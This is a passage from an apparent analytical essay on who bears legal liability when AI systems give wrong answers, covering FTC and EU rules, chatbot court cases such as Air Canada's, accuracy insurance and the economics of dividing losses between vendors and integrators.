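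The FTC has become less willing to hold companies responsible for what users might do with their tools. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological reasons. DiResta explains that under the proposal, a wrong answer doesn't by itself break the law, but a company can deceive customers by misstating how likely wrong answers are.

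The lawyer Bilal Sayyed supports treating hallucinations differently from deliberate steering. But in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC infers a promise of the best possible answer from slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". He considers these puffery, vague boasts that the law assumes nobody takes literally. If he is right, vendors have an awkward incentive to publish slogans instead of numbers, because they must be able to support a number but may not have to support a slogan.

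### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the substantiation rule by requiring some vendors to disclose accuracy figures even if they don't advertise them. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, what accuracy to expect and which known circumstances could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Deployers must follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs.

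High-risk uses include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs outside approval, but a scribe that only drafts notes may not be. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number. It also treats an integrator that puts its own name on a high-risk system as the provider, so the integrator can't leave the declaration to the original vendor.

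Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. An integrator therefore can't assume its supplier already has to provide these figures.

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for wrong outputs. For injuries, the more important law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which came into force in December 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

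The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If a scribe adds warfarin to a note and the patient suffers a dangerous bleed, the patient could claim against the scribe's maker, and also against the vendor of the underlying model if a defect in the model made the scribe defective. Neither company would owe the patient less because a doctor had signed the note, although either might later recover some of the money from the clinic.

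Proving a defect in an AI model is difficult, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive exempts people who release free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the result. That matches the outcome in the Workado case, where the company answered for a model that students had given away. A pupil wrongly accused because of the detector would probably get no compensation. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not a lost school place or purely financial losses.

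Courts also have yet to settle how the directive applies to software whose only fault is a false statement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product because it printed an inaccurate health tip. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The recitals to the new directive likewise exclude information from the definition of a product. The maker of a scribe might argue that the scribe's note is information too, while the patient would reply that the defect is in the software that wrote it.

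### Promises in the advertisement, warnings in the contract

Vendors often advertise accuracy but disclaim it in the contract. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its consumer terms of December 2024 not to treat output as their only source of truth and to check its accuracy before using it. It also limits its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, which comes to $240 for someone paying $20 a month.

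A warning in the contract doesn't necessarily excuse a false claim in an advertisement, though the instruction to check is sensible and no vendor can promise that every answer will be right. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that under the FTC's proposal, a disclaimer must be prominent enough to change a customer's impression, and one buried in the terms of service would fail. Sayyed, who disputes much of the proposal, agrees with this part. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

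Disclaimers are more effective between businesses. If a contract states that it replaces everything the salesperson said, an integrator may struggle to recover money over a figure that appeared only in a brochure. An integrator that depends on an accuracy figure should have it written into the contract, along with the kinds of input it covers and how it will be measured.

### How courts have treated false answers

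The best-known case concerns an integrator, Air Canada. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument that a tribunal in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In February 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

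Vendors won two later cases. In one, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer.

In the other, a Chinese chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* explains that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim. The court held that a chatbot can't bind its provider to such a promise. It also held that the provider would be liable only if it was at fault, and found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations.

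A German court was stricter about stopping a false statement. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Such an injunction bars the company from repeating the statement but doesn't award damages.

These cases don't establish a general rule that integrators lose and vendors win. Moffatt had spent money because of the false answer, whereas the journalist didn't believe the one he got and the student could show no actual harm. The cases were also decided under different countries' laws, and the Canadian decision doesn't bind other courts.

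The rulings give vendors a reason to keep using warnings, even though experiments found little sign that disclaimers help people rely on AI more appropriately. A warning can therefore protect a vendor in court without preventing many mistakes. Courts could reduce this problem by giving more weight to a vendor's safeguards than to its disclaimers.

### Warranties and insurance

A few companies sell insurance that pays when a model performs worse than promised. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered it since 2018. A vendor guarantees a level of performance to its customers, and Munich Re covers the vendor's cost if the model falls short. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses from underperforming AI. In one example from the launch, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

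Insurance against a model's errors makes an accuracy claim more credible, because the insurer loses money if the claim is wrong. The insurer also has a reason to test the model before setting a price. But if the policy pays only for errors above a stated rate, the buyer still bears all the losses from errors below it.

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical clinic's scribe guarantees that no more than 1% of notes will be harmful, and pays for every harmful note beyond that. The clinic produces 24,000 notes a year, and 1.5% of them, or 360, are harmful. The vendor pays for 120 of these, and the clinic or its patients bear the cost of the other 240.

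The clinic would also have to prove that the rate was above 1%. One month's sample of 300 notes would be too small, but after a year the clinic should have found about 54 harmful notes instead of the 36 expected at 1%, which would be fairly strong evidence. The contract has to specify who grades the notes, because the vendor would gain from a lenient standard and the clinic from a harsh one.

An integrator's ordinary business insurance may not cover the gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to write general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

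### Who can prevent the errors more cheaply

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. For many AI errors, that seems to be the vendor, which knows how it trained the model and can fix a problem once for every customer. Suppose 500 clinics use an AI scribe that sometimes invents physical examinations after telephone consultations. If the vendor can fix this for $1 million, the fix costs $2,000 per clinic, compared with the $10,000 each clinic would otherwise spend on extra checks.

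The answer changes if only 20 of the clinics hold telephone consultations. Those clinics could check their own notes for a total of $200,000, a fifth of the cost of fixing the model. They also know things the vendor doesn't, such as their mix of patients and what happens to a note after the doctor signs it. A vendor of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer is using it to sort emails or record drug doses. If the vendor had to pay for every error, it might raise prices for everyone or forbid medical uses.

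Integrators can prevent errors cheaply only if they can test the system. A small clinic may lack the staff to grade 1,200 notes and the bargaining power to negotiate a contract, and an unannounced update can outdate its tests. Workado had no such excuse, because the students had already run the relevant tests and published the results. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules.

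Putting the whole loss on one side also gives the other less reason to be careful, whether that means a clinic reading the notes or a vendor checking its accuracy figure. A sensible division would hold the vendor responsible for the truth of its figure and for unannounced changes, and the integrator for using the model on work the figure doesn't cover.

The patient can't control either risk, and should be able to recover the full loss from one company without first working out which was to blame. The EU directive allows this when several companies are liable for the same injury, and leaves them to divide the cost among themselves. An accuracy claim that names the model version, the mix of inputs and an expiry date, as deVadoss's conformance claim does, would make that division easier, because a court could tell whether the figure was false or the integrator had applied a true figure to the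 wrong work.
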